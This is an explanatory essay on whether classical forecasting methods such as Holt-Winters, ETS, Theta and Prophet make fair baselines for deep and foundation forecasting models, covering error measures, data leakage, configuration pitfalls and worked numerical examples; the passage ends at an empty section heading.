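# Whether Prophet, Holt-Winters and other classical baselines are fair comparators for deep forecasting models

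## Forecasting baselines and what makes a comparison fair

Time-series forecasting uses a quantity's past values to predict its future ones, such as a shop's sales next month or a region's electricity demand tomorrow. Statisticians and econometricians developed most of the methods in everyday use. Holt-Winters exponential smoothing keeps running estimates of a series' level, trend and seasonal pattern and updates them with each new observation. ARIMA forecasts from a series' own past values and past errors. Prophet, which Facebook (now Meta) released in 2017, fits a curve made of trend, seasonal and holiday terms. Machine-learning researchers have since proposed many neural networks for forecasting, and a paper that introduces one usually includes a table showing that the network has a smaller error than some of these older methods.

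Researchers run established methods, called baselines, on the same task as a new forecasting network to show whether the network adds anything. How much the comparison proves depends on which baselines they picked, how they set them up and how they scored them. The comparison favors the network if a baseline is badly configured, and favors the baseline if the network has had too little training or lacks information that the baseline had.

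### The task and the simplest rules

A forecast starts from a history of observations $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The last of them is the forecast origin, and the number of future steps to predict, $H$, is the horizon. A point forecast gives one number per step. A quantile forecast gives a number that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. For example, the 90% quantile of demand is the stock that should be enough nine times in ten.

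The naive rule repeats the last value at every step: $\hat y_{T+h} = y_T$. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that this is the best possible forecast in theory for a random walk, a series in which each new value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise. A more complex method that scores better on such a series has done so by luck. The paper counts stock prices and wind speeds among the real series that come close to a random walk.

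For seasonal data, the usual rule is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last seasonal cycle, so the forecast for next January is last January's value. With $m$ steps in a cycle (12 for monthly data), the forecast for the coming cycle is $\hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m}$. For quantiles, the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* suggests taking them directly from past observations, so with 100 observations, the fifth largest serves as the 95% quantile.

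Naive 2 combines the latest level with an average seasonal shape. It was the reference method in the M4 competition, a 2018 forecasting contest on 100,000 series. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) describes how the organisers computed it. They first tested the correlation between values one cycle apart to decide whether a series was seasonal. If it was, they estimated a factor for each season, divided the series by these factors, carried the last adjusted value forward and multiplied it by the factor for the season being forecast. Suppose a monthly series ends in December at 130, with a December factor of 1.3 and a January factor of 0.8. The adjusted level is 100, so the January forecast is 80, whereas the plain naive forecast would be 130.

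### ARIMA, and where a model gets its parameters

ARIMA is short for autoregressive integrated moving average. The "integrated" part refers to differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous step, or since the same point one cycle earlier, and so removes a trend or a seasonal pattern. The model then predicts the next change from the last $p$ changes and the last $q$ errors. With one of each and one round of differencing, it reads

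$$\Delta y_t = \phi\, \Delta y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\, \varepsilon_{t-1},$$

where $\Delta y_t$ is the change at time $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ the error, and $\phi$ and $\theta$ are weights to estimate. Automatic selection software such as AutoARIMA chooses $p$, $q$ and the number of differences for each series, using statistical tests and a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. With one difference and no lagged terms, the model's forecast is the naive one. With one difference and one lagged error, it is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing, the version that tracks only a level.

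ARIMA in this form is a local model, with parameters estimated from one series, so a retailer with a thousand products needs a thousand fitted models. A global model has one set of parameters estimated on many series together, although it still forecasts each product from that product's own recent values. Most neural forecasting models are global. Time-series foundation models are large networks pre-trained on a big and varied collection of series, which users then apply zero-shot, meaning to a new series without any training on it.

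### Error measures

Two familiar measures average the errors over the horizon, one in absolute value and one squared:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h}|, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} (y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h})^2 .$$

The best forecast depends on whether errors are measured as absolute or squared. The median of the possible outcomes minimises the expected absolute error and the mean minimises the expected squared error, and the two can be far apart for skewed data such as sporadic sales. Both measures also depend on the scale of the series, so an average over many series mostly reflects the ones with large values.

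The symmetric mean absolute percentage error gets rid of the units by dividing each error by the average size of forecast and outcome:

$$\mathrm{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{|y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h}|}{(|y_{T+h}| + |\hat y_{T+h}|)/2}.$$

Despite its name, symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) treats high and low forecasts unequally. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5% and a forecast of 90 has an error of 10.5%, so the measure favours methods that forecast a little high. It also works poorly near zero. When the outcome is exactly zero, every nonzero forecast has an error of 200%.

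Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error as a way round the divisions by zero that spoil percentage and relative errors. It divides the forecast's error by the average error that a naive rule makes within the training data:

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{S_m}, \qquad \text{where } S_m = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{i=1}^{T-m} |y_{i+m} - y_i|.$$

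Setting $m$ to the length of the seasonal cycle scales errors by those of the seasonal naive forecast, while $m=1$ uses the plain naive forecast. In a series of six half-yearly values, 20, 30, 22, 34, 24 and 36, the first four can serve as history and the last two as the test. With $m=2$, the seasonal differences in the history are 2 and 4, so the denominator is their average, 3. A model that forecasts 23 and 32 has absolute errors of 1 and 4, which average 2.5, so its MASE is 2.5/3 = 0.83.

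That score is worse than the seasonal naive rule's, even though it is below 1. The rule forecasts 22 and 34, misses by 2 each time and has a MASE of 0.67. The denominator is the rule's average error on the training data, and the test period happened to be easier to forecast. The score also depends on the seasonal period used in the denominator. With $m=1$, the denominator is 10 and the model's two forecasts have a MASE of 0.25. At long horizons, MASE usually makes forecasts look worse than they are. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the denominator uses one-step-ahead naive errors, and forecasting one step ahead is easier than forecasting many, so even good long-range forecasts can score well above 1.

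M4 used the overall weighted average, which compares a method with Naive 2 on the test period itself:

$$\mathrm{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{sMAPE}}{\mathrm{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive 2}}} + \frac{\mathrm{MASE}}{\mathrm{MASE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right).$$

The four quantities are averages over all the series, and a score below 1 is better than Naive 2. The contest's rules used this score for point forecasts, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page.

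Quantile forecasts need their own error measure, commonly the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 per unit when it is below, so a forecast that is 10 units too low has a loss of 9 and one that is 10 units too high has a loss of 1. At the 50% quantile, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

### Test periods and leakage

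A forecaster can hold back the end of each series and forecast it once. With a single series, this gives one forecast for each step ahead, all from the same period, and a method may look good only because that period suited it. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from several successive cut-off dates, using only the data before each. With ten years of monthly data, one might forecast year eight from the first seven years, year nine from the first eight, and year ten from the first nine.

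Evaluators also choose how often to refit each model as the forecast origin moves forward. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, forecasters usually re-estimate exponential smoothing and ARIMA models at each new origin, but mostly feed a machine-learning model the new observations and retrain it only occasionally. A table that mixes the two practices compares retraining frequency as well as methods.

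Data leakage is the presence of test data, or data closely related to it, in a model's training set. Normalising a series or separating out its seasonality before splitting off the test period can cause leakage, because the transformed training data then contains information from the test period. Leakage can also occur in global models, which are trained on many series together. When those series cover different dates, as in M4, one series' training period can include an economic shock that falls in another's test period.

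Pre-training makes leakage much harder to guard against. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where a test dataset also appears in the training collection (sometimes under another name or at another time resolution), from indirect leakage through correlated series. In their example of indirect leakage, a model is trained on the German DAX share index through the COVID-19 crash and then forecasts the American S&P 500 over the same weeks. It can reproduce the shape of a crash that nobody forecasting at the time could have known about. A local baseline fitted to the S&P 500's own past lacks this information, so the comparison unfairly favours the foundation model.

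### Six questions inside one

Critics may call a baseline unfair for any of six reasons, and a comparison can fail on one while being sound on the other five. Each kind of unfairness can favour either the classical baseline or the deep model.

One complaint about comparisons is that the chosen method represents its class poorly. Hewamalage and colleagues report that they regularly find papers at leading machine-learning venues that use inadequate benchmarks, such as non-seasonal models for long-range forecasts of seasonal series. The same complaint applies to a statistical paper that uses one small recurrent network to represent all of deep learning.

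A strong method can still forecast poorly if it is badly configured. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) advises organisations to find out first exactly what the statistical benchmarks were and how the researchers tuned them. Careless set-up harms neural models too. Hewamalage and colleagues show that machine-learning models trained on a steadily rising series, without any preparation of the data, can barely predict values above the range they were trained on. ARIMA handles the trend only by differencing the series first, and researchers can do the same for a network, so this result is not evidence, as some papers claim, that ARIMA copes with trends and machine learning does not.

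Fairness also depends on the information each side receives. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, gave every classical method the true length of the seasonal cycle but gave Google's foundation model TimesFM-3 only the raw numbers. They defend this as ordinary practice because an analyst usually knows that data are monthly. That is reasonable, but it still gives the classical methods an advantage. The opposite imbalance often arises when a network receives covariates, such as prices, promotions and holidays, and an ARIMA model that could have used them does not. Access to other series is the hardest case to judge. Learning from thousands of series is a strength of global models, and it would be odd to forbid it. But if the only baselines are local, the results don't separate the benefit of the neural network from that of the extra data. Including a simple linear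 model trained on the same collection would help to separate them.

Fourth, a fair comparison depends on whether each model was trained for the error measure and horizon on which it is scored. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score by MAE but train only their own model to minimise absolute error, while every competitor minimises squared error. The horizon can also differ. Akaike's information criterion, which is often used for automatic model selection, in effect favours the model with the smallest squared error one step ahead, whereas a network may have been trained directly on the full horizon. The network is at a disadvantage if it was trained on squared error and is scored by MASE. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since Hewamalage and colleagues also cite work in which training on one measure and scoring on another hardly affected accuracy.

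Averaging several forecasts tends to cancel their individual errors, so comparing a single model with an ensemble is unfair. Hyndman criticizes foundation-model papers that claim to beat classical methods after testing them only individually, when those methods had performed well in combination. For this reason, Ebrahim and colleagues include an equal-weight average of three automatic methods. Similarly, a statistical ensemble's win over one training run of a network does not show that it would beat an average of ten such runs.

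Finally, a fair comparison should account for practical drawbacks, which most accuracy tables leave out. Hyndman lists computing time, hosting, dependence on a vendor and limited interpretability as drawbacks of foundation models, and doubts that a small gain in accuracy always justifies them. But a single pre-trained model can be the better choice for an organisation with a very large number of series, because it avoids the work of fitting and maintaining a separate statistical model for each. This counts only the user's work and leaves out the pre-training, which the user does not pay for directly.

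### A minimum and a best alternative

How strictly to apply these questions depends on what the baseline is for. Some baselines set a minimum that any method must beat. In *A forecast ensemble benchmark* (2018), on R-bloggers, Hyndman wrote that every week he received papers whose new methods could not beat even the simplest benchmark, and that he rejected them without review. A minimum baseline can be crude, but it must suit the data. Monthly ice-cream sales are seasonal, for example, so a non-seasonal naive forecast is too easy to beat to be a useful test.

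Other baselines represent the best available alternative, and a claim that neural networks forecast better than classical methods needs a comparison with one of these. Besides naive rules, the R-bloggers post covers automatically selected exponential smoothing and ARIMA models, and Theta, a method that averages a straight-line trend with a smoothed forecast. Opinions differ on what the minimum baseline should be. Franses (2019) argues that a model with one difference and one lagged error, equivalent to simple exponential smoothing, should often replace the random walk, the standard benchmark in many economic studies. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) see a related failing in machine learning, where researchers test mostly on strongly periodic data and overlook how well classical methods that need little computation perform on it.

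Prophet and Holt-Winters can both serve as minimum baselines. A new network that loses to either on suitable data has a problem, regardless of its other results. But neither is necessarily the best alternative to a network. Holt-Winters is one member of the exponential smoothing family, and automatic selection can choose it or a different member for each series. Prophet is one curve-fitting model, and a network that beats it might still lose to automatic ARIMA or an average of several statistical methods. For a company that already runs Prophet, though, a well-configured Prophet is the right comparator, because the company is deciding whether to replace it.

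## How Holt-Winters and its relatives forecast

Exponential smoothing forecasts a series from running averages that give the most weight to recent observations. In *Exponential smoothing*, Gardner (2006) traces the idea to Robert G. Brown, who devised it in 1944 to track submarines for the US Navy and later used it to forecast demand for spare parts. In the 1950s, Charles Holt independently developed versions for data with a trend and for seasonal data. Winters tested Holt's methods on real series in 1960, and the seasonal version is now named after both men.

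### From a running level to Holt-Winters

The simplest version keeps a single number, the level $\ell_t$, and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

$$\ell_t = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1} + \alpha y_t.$$

The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest observation has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. At $\alpha = 1$, the level is the last observation, which gives the naive forecast. The forecast for every future step is the current level, so it is a flat line and falls behind a series that keeps rising.

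Holt's method adds a running estimate of the trend $b_t$, the expected change per step. The old level and trend together predict the next value, $p_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}$, and the new observation then updates both:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t &= (1-\alpha)\,p_t + \alpha y_t,\\
b_t &= (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1} + \beta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}),\\
\hat y_{t+h} &= \ell_t + h\,b_t .
\end{aligned}$$

The new level is a weighted average of the prediction $p_t$ and the observation. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the trend follows recent changes in the level.

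Holt-Winters adds one seasonal term for each position in the cycle, so four for quarterly data and twelve for monthly data. In the additive version, which the textbook chapter *Holt-Winters’ seasonal method* sets out, $p_t$ and the trend equation stay the same and the other equations become

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t &= (1-\alpha)\,p_t + \alpha (y_t - s_{t-m}),\\
s_t &= (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m} + \gamma (y_t - p_t),\\
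\hat y_{t+h} &= \ell_t + h\,b_t + s_{t+h-m} \quad (h \le m).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps in a cycle, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the seasonal terms change. Beyond one full cycle, the forecast reuses the latest set of seasonal terms.

The multiplicative version treats each seasonal term as a factor. It divides where the additive version subtracts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t &= (1-\alpha)\,p_t + \alpha \frac{y_t}{s_{t-m}},\\
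s_t &= (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m} + \gamma \frac{y_t}{p_t},\\
\hat y_{t+h} &= (\ell_t + h\,b_t)\,s_{t+h-m} \quad (h \le m).
\end{aligned}$$

The two versions differ most when a series grows. At a level of 100, an additive seasonal term of +10 and a multiplicative factor of 1.1 both give 110. If the level doubles, the additive version gives 210 and the multiplicative version gives 220. The additive version therefore suits seasonal swings of constant size, and the multiplicative version suits swings that grow with the level.

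Software normally estimates the three smoothing parameters and the starting level, trend and seasonal values by minimising the squared one-step-ahead errors on the historical data.

### One quarterly update

Suppose a quarterly series has a level of 100 and a trend of 2, and the seasonal term for the coming quarter is +10. The parameters are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. The forecast for the quarter is 100 + 2 + 10 = 112, but the observation turns out to be 120. The updates are

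$$\begin{aligned}
\text{level} &= 0.5\,(100 + 2) + 0.5\,(120 - 10) = 106,\\
\text{trend} &= 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1\,(106 - 100) = 2.4,\\
\text{seasonal term} &= 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3\,(120 - 102) = 12.4 .
\end{aligned}$$

The forecast for the same quarter next year is 106 + 4 × 2.4 + 12.4 = 128, up from 120 before the observation arrived. The higher level adds 4, the steeper trend adds 1.6 and the larger seasonal term adds 2.4.

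Holt-Winters lets its seasonal terms change unless $\gamma$ is close to zero, although critics often say that it assumes fixed patterns. At $\gamma = 0$ the seasonal term in the example would stay at 10 and the forecast would be 125.6. At $\gamma = 0.3$ the term moves, but slowly, because each quarter's term gets only one update a year. After three years the old value still has a weight of 0.7³, or about 34%. Foresight's *The Legacy of Holt-Winters* (2010) lists this ability to follow changes, such as new shopping habits at Christmas, as one reason the method is popular with companies. Ebrahim and colleagues test the method on simulated series whose seasonality evolves.

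*Holt-Winters’ seasonal method* shows the adaptation in data on the number of nights that international visitors spent in Australia each quarter. Between 2005 and 2015, the seasonal swings grew along with the total. In the additive fit, the first-quarter term rose from 9.5 to 12.2 million nights and the second-quarter term fell from −9.1 to −13.0 million. In the multiplicative fit, the four seasonal factors barely moved over the eleven years, because the rising level already accounted for the wider swings. A near-zero $\gamma$ can thus be a sensible estimate, since the method could have updated the seasonal pattern but a fixed one described this history well.

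The value of $\gamma$ may not carry over from one program to another, however. Many texts use an older seasonal equation, which subtracts the new level, rather than the old level plus trend, from the observation. With $\gamma = 0.3$, that equation gives a seasonal term of 11.2 and a forecast of 126.8. Reproducing the 12.4 above requires $\gamma = 0.6$.

The criticism that Holt-Winters is rigid applies more strongly to two other parts of the method, the seasonal period and the shape of the trend. The user fixes the period $m$ in advance, and no later observation changes it. Easter, for example, moves between March and April, so a monthly model's seasonal terms for those two months are partly wrong in most years. The trend's estimated slope can change with each observation, but standard Holt-Winters always extends the latest slope in a straight line over the whole forecast horizon.

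### Damping the trend

Straight-line trends tend to overshoot at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, addressed this by shrinking the trend a little at each future step. Without seasonality, their forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_t,$$

where the damping parameter $\phi$ is usually between 0 and 1. The updates, including the prediction $p_t$, also replace $b_{t-1}$ with $\phi b_{t-1}$. At $\phi = 1$ this is Holt's method, and at $\phi = 0$ it is simple exponential smoothing. In between, the forecast flattens out towards $\ell_t + \phi b_t/(1-\phi)$. With a trend of 2.4 per quarter, an undamped forecast adds 48 over five years. With $\phi = 0.9$ it adds 19, and it can never add more than 21.6. According to the textbook chapter *Trend methods*, forecasters usually keep $\phi$ between 0.8 and 0.98, since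 smaller values damp very strongly and larger ones are hard to tell from no damping.

Gardner and McKenzie tested trend damping on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition. Damping made little difference one step ahead, where the mean absolute percentage error was 8.3% with it and 8.7% without it. Eighteen steps ahead, it reduced the error from 24.8% to 21.7%. The benefit depended on the data. In a subset of 111 series, the fitted model damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but in only about a fifth of the yearly ones, most of which had a strong trend.

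Their results also show a larger effect, unrelated to damping. When the competition ran Holt's undamped method on the same series, the error at eighteen steps was 48.3%. Gardner and McKenzie attribute the difference from their own run to starting values, which they took from a simple regression line. The competition's procedure often produced negative initial forecasts, which distorted the parameter estimates. The median errors were much closer, at 13.0% and 13.6%, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for most of the gap. A new method that halved the competition's error for Holt's method would have seemed a major improvement, even though it was barely more accurate than Holt's method with sensible starting values.

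### The ETS family and automatic selection

ETS stands for error, trend and seasonality, the three components that define each model in the family. OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* lists nine combinations of trend (none, additive or damped) and seasonality (none, additive or multiplicative). It leaves out multiplicative trends, which grow by a percentage at each step, because they tend to forecast poorly. Errors can be additive, with a constant typical size, or multiplicative, with a size proportional to the forecast, which brings the total to 18 models. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) describes how the widely used `ets()` function in R drops the numerically unstable combinations and considers 15 models by default.

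The function fits the candidates and keeps the one with the lowest AICc, a version of Akaike's information criterion for small samples:

$$\mathrm{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}.$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood (higher for a better fit), $T$ is the number of observations, and $k$ is the number of estimated quantities, including starting values. Simple exponential smoothing has $k=3$: the parameter $\alpha$, the starting level and the error variance. Additive Holt-Winters on monthly data has $k=17$, mainly because it needs eleven free seasonal starting values.

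The penalty for those extra values is large on short series. With 36 months of data, the last two terms of the formula add up to 6.75 for simple smoothing and 68 for Holt-Winters. If both models have additive normal errors, Holt-Winters has the lower AICc only if its mean squared error is less than about a fifth of the simpler model's. With 120 months, the threshold rises to about three quarters. Automatic selection can therefore leave out a real but moderate seasonal pattern when the history is short, and *fETSmcs* (2022) notes that information criteria tend to pick simple models in practice. An analyst who knows that the data are seasonal can rule out the non-seasonal candidates.

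Packages also differ in how they select a model. *Smooth forecasting with the smooth package in R* (Svetunkov, 2023) describes a function that can fit all 30 possible models, including those with multiplicative trends. It starts with a non-seasonal model, checks whether adding a seasonal component lowers the criterion, then checks for a trend, and fits only the models that remain plausible. When a results table lists a baseline as "ETS", readers can't tell which selection procedure was used.

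It is unclear whether choosing a model for each series improves accuracy. Gardner calls the research inconclusive and says it is still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. On the yearly series of the M3 competition, whose results appeared in 2000, the damped trend was more accurate than automatically selected models at every horizon. It also did better overall on the quarterly series, and the two were about equally accurate on the monthly series. Gardner co-invented the damped trend, but the figures come from other researchers' published results. The figures are also old, and the selection procedure chose among 24 models, including the multiplicative trends that `ets()` now leaves out by default, so the current version might do better.

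ETS also provides quantile forecasts, because it models the errors. By default, `ets()` assumes these errors are normally distributed. Gardner expected intervals calculated this way to be too narrow, as similar ones had been on earlier competition data. On a benchmark that scores quantiles, an ETS baseline could therefore have good point forecasts and still lose because of its default intervals.

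OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* shows that additive Holt-Winters is equivalent to a seasonal ARIMA model with many restrictions on its parameters. The multiplicative versions have no ARIMA equivalent, so a study that includes automatic ARIMA still has a reason to include ETS.

### Theta and fixed seasonal indices

Theta starts by fitting a straight line $a + bt$ to the whole series. It then builds new series, called theta lines, that exaggerate or remove the original's departures from that line:

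$$Z_t(\theta) = \theta\,y_t + (1-\theta)(a + bt).$$

The Theta method fits a straight line to a series and multiplies the series' departures from that line by $\theta$. Setting $\theta = 0$ leaves only the line, and setting $\theta = 2$ doubles every departure. The standard method extends the line, forecasts the $\theta = 2$ series with simple exponential smoothing, and averages the two forecasts equally. *The Optimised Theta Method* (2015) also allows other values of $\theta$ and unequal weights, provided the weighted series still add up to the original.

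Forecasters at first regarded Theta as complicated. Gardner recounts that Hyndman and Billah later showed it is the same as simple exponential smoothing plus a constant drift of half the fitted line's slope. If the line rises by 2 per quarter, Theta's forecasts rise by 1. Halving the slope is another way of being cautious about trends, although Gardner notes that nobody knows why half should be better than another fraction. Theta had the best results in M3, according to *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020).

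Theta has no seasonal component, so for seasonal data, forecasters normally apply it to a seasonally adjusted series and then put the seasonality back, as in Naive 2. The seasonal factors come from classical decomposition, which averages each season's factor over the whole history. If the fourth quarter's factor has risen steadily from 1.1 to 1.3, the average is about 1.2, and a fourth-quarter forecast is about 8% too low even if the underlying level is right. Svetunkov shows a similar problem with half-hourly electricity demand, where the residuals still have a seasonal pattern because the decomposition assumes constant seasonal components.

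The criticism that a method keeps seasonality fixed therefore applies much more to standard Theta than to Holt-Winters. It also applies to Prophet's fitted seasonal curve and to some baselines labelled exponential smoothing. For example, Gardner and McKenzie ran their damped and undamped models on series that the competition organisers had already seasonally adjusted, so neither model could update the seasonal pattern.

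### What the family leaves out

Holt-Winters can model only one seasonal cycle, and its length must be a whole number of time steps. Hourly data usually have daily, weekly and yearly cycles. Weekly data have a yearly cycle of about 52.18 weeks, so a model with a period of 52 becomes misaligned with the calendar by another week every five or six years.

*Complex seasonality*, from OTexts, uses data on the number of calls to a North American bank in each five-minute interval. Each weekday has 169 intervals, so a five-day working week has 845. A Holt-Winters model with a period of 169 can capture the daily pattern but not the higher call volume on Mondays. A period of 845 captures both but requires 845 seasonal terms, each updated at most 33 times in the 33 weeks of data.

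Several variants handle more than one seasonal cycle. Taylor added a second seasonal equation to Holt-Winters for half-hourly electricity demand, so that one equation covers the daily cycle and the other the weekly cycle. Gardner reports that this version, with a correction for leftover correlation in the errors, forecast better than both standard Holt-Winters and an ARIMA model with two seasonal cycles. TBATS replaces the separate seasonal terms with sine and cosine waves whose coefficients can change over time. De Livera (2017), in *Modeling time series with complex seasonal patterns using exponential smoothing*, developed this approach for data with several cycles and for cycles whose length is not a whole number. According to an earlier edition of *Complex seasonality*, TBATS can be very slow on long series.

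*MSTL* (2021) instead separates a series into a trend, several seasonal components and a remainder. A forecaster can then repeat the last cycle of each seasonal component and forecast the rest with ETS. The seasonal components can change over time unless the forecaster chooses the "periodic" option, which holds them constant, as noted in *LSTM-MSNet* (2019), which uses such decompositions to prepare data for a neural network. Two studies could therefore both report an MSTL baseline when only one let the seasonality change.

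Standard Holt-Winters also takes no covariates. If a shop plans a promotion for next month, the model cannot use that fact, and after the promotion it treats part of the jump in sales as a higher level. ETS with regressors removes this limit. *Demand forecasting in supply chain* (2019) adds price, with a constant coefficient, to an ETS model, so a given price cut always has the same effect. Svetunkov's package can also choose which covariates to include. TBATS does not accept any. Any model that uses covariates needs their future values to make a forecast. A shop knows its planned prices, but it must rely on a forecast for tomorrow's temperature.

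Information from other series is harder to add. Holt-Winters is a local model, so it cannot use the yearly pattern of similar products to forecast a product with only three months of sales. Researchers have developed versions that smooth several series jointly, but Gardner found only one test on real data. It used two pairs of Israeli tourism series, and the joint model was significantly more accurate than separate ones. That result is encouraging, but the test was far smaller than the thousands of series on which a global neural model trains.

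### Careless set-ups

A missing seasonal period does the most obvious damage. If quarterly data are entered without one, automatic selection considers only the six non-seasonal ETS models. In the Australian tourism data, where the level is about 63 million nights, even a non-seasonal forecast with the correct level and trend would miss by 12 or 13 million nights in the first and second quarters. A wrong period can be almost as harmful and is harder to notice, because the model still has seasonal terms. With a period of 12 on daily data, the same seasonal term applies to a Monday, then a Saturday, then a Thursday, so the weekly pattern largely averages out.

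An error in an undamped trend matters little over a few steps but can make a long forecast badly wrong. If the estimated slope is too high by 0.1 per step, the forecast is 30 units too high after 300 steps. With $\phi = 0.98$, the weakest damping in the usual range, the same error never adds more than 4.9 units. Software defaults make this problem easy to overlook. R Documentation's *Holt-Winters Filtering* lists no damping option for R's older Holt-Winters function, which also fits the additive version unless the user asks for the multiplicative one.

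Some studies set the smoothing parameters by hand. Gardner wrote in 2006 that there was no longer any excuse for this, since even a spreadsheet can search for good values. Re-estimating the parameters as new data arrive may also improve accuracy. Fildes and colleagues found that, on 261 telecommunications series, re-optimising the parameters at every forecast origin gave more accurate forecasts than optimising them once or setting them arbitrarily. Gardner cautions that these series were unusually well behaved. These searches normally minimise one-step-ahead errors, but they can also optimise for a longer horizon, such as 18 steps.

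It is a mistake to apply one rigid form to every series. In the tourism example, the additive model forecasts 76.1 million nights for the first quarter of 2016, while the multiplicative model, which fits better, forecasts 80.1 million. But multiplicative seasonality is not a safe universal choice either, because it is unsuitable for series that contain zeros or negative values. A damped trend is a more defensible default because $\phi$ is estimated separately for each series, so the same equations can produce a nearly straight trend for one product and a nearly flat forecast for another.

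## Prophet as a model and as a baseline

Prophet fits one function of calendar time to the whole history of a series and extends it, whereas Holt-Winters, Theta and ARIMA build their forecasts outwards from the latest observations. Sean Taylor and Ben Letham developed Prophet at Facebook and described it in *Forecasting at Scale* (2018), published in *The American Statistician*.

Facebook needed forecasts to plan its computing capacity and set goals. In *Prophet*, the post announcing the software's release, Taylor and Letham (2017) wrote that completely automatic methods can be brittle and are often too inflexible to incorporate useful assumptions. They added in their paper that the analysts who made the forecasts usually knew their products well but had little training in time series. They therefore wanted a model that would run on many business series with its default settings, and whose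 settings these analysts could understand and change.

### The curve and its parts

The model is a sum of three components and an error:

$$y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $g$ is the trend, $s$ the seasonal pattern, $h$ the effect of holidays and $\varepsilon_t$ normally distributed noise.

By default, the trend is a chain of straight lines. It starts at $g_0$ with slope $k$, and at each changepoint $c_j$ the slope changes by $\delta_j$:

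$$g(t) = g_0 + k\,t + \sum_{j:\,c_j<t} \delta_j\,(t-c_j).$$

If a series grows by 2 a month and $\delta_j = -1.5$ at month 24, it grows by 0.5 a month from then on, without a jump. The forecast extends the last slope in a straight line, as undamped Holt-Winters does.

For growth that must level off, the analyst can choose a logistic curve instead:

$$g(t) = \frac{C}{1+\exp(-k\,(t-t_0))}.$$

The curve rises towards a capacity $C$ and reaches half of it at time $t_0$. The analyst has to supply $C$, for example the number of people in a country who have internet access. The capacity can vary over time, and the growth rate $k$ can change at changepoints.

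An analyst who knows when a product launched can enter that date as a changepoint. Otherwise, Prophet spreads 25 candidate changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the history and estimates a slope change $\delta_j$ at each. Taylor and Letham give every $\delta_j$ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and a scale $\tau$. This prior adds a penalty proportional to $|\delta_j|/\tau$, which keeps most of the slope changes at or close to zero. The default $\tau$ is 0.05. A smaller value makes the trend stiffer, and a larger one lets it follow the data more closely, including the noise.

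Because the last 20% of the history has no candidate changepoints, a few odd observations at the end cannot bend the trend. But this also makes Prophet slow to react to real changes. Suppose a series grew by 10 a year for nine years and then stayed flat for a year. The final straight segment covers the last two years, one with growth and one without, so its slope is between 5 and 7 a year, and Prophet forecasts continued growth even though the series has stopped growing.

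The seasonal pattern is a sum of sine and cosine waves, known as a Fourier series:

$$s(t) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(a_n\cos\frac{2\pi n t}{P} + b_n\sin\frac{2\pi n t}{P}\right).$$

For a yearly pattern in daily data, the cycle length $P$ is 365.25 days and the default $N$ is 10, which gives 20 coefficients, while Holt-Winters would need 365 seasonal terms. For a weekly pattern, $P$ is 7 and $N$ is 3. Prophet adds the patterns together, so unlike standard Holt-Winters it can combine several cycles of any length.

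Ten yearly waves give a smooth curve. The shortest lasts about 37 days, so the curve cannot follow a spike on a single day. Holiday terms do that job. The analyst supplies a list of past and future dates for each holiday $i$, and the model estimates one effect $\kappa_i$ for all of them:

$$h(t) = \sum_i \kappa_i\,\mathbf{1}[t \in D_i],$$

where $D_i$ is the set of dates and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 on those dates and 0 otherwise. If a shop sells about 40 units fewer than usual on Easter Sunday, the forecast for next Easter Sunday drops by about 40, whether it falls in March or April. The analyst can also widen the window to cover the days around a holiday, and can add other covariates in the same way.

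By default, Prophet uses a linear trend, additive seasonality and no holidays. It adds yearly seasonality if the history covers about two years. It finds the single most probable set of parameters and gives an 80% interval around the forecast. It computes this interval by simulating future slope changes as frequent and as large as the past ones. The interval leaves out uncertainty about the seasonal curve unless the user asks for full Bayesian sampling, which is slower.

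### What a fixed curve misses

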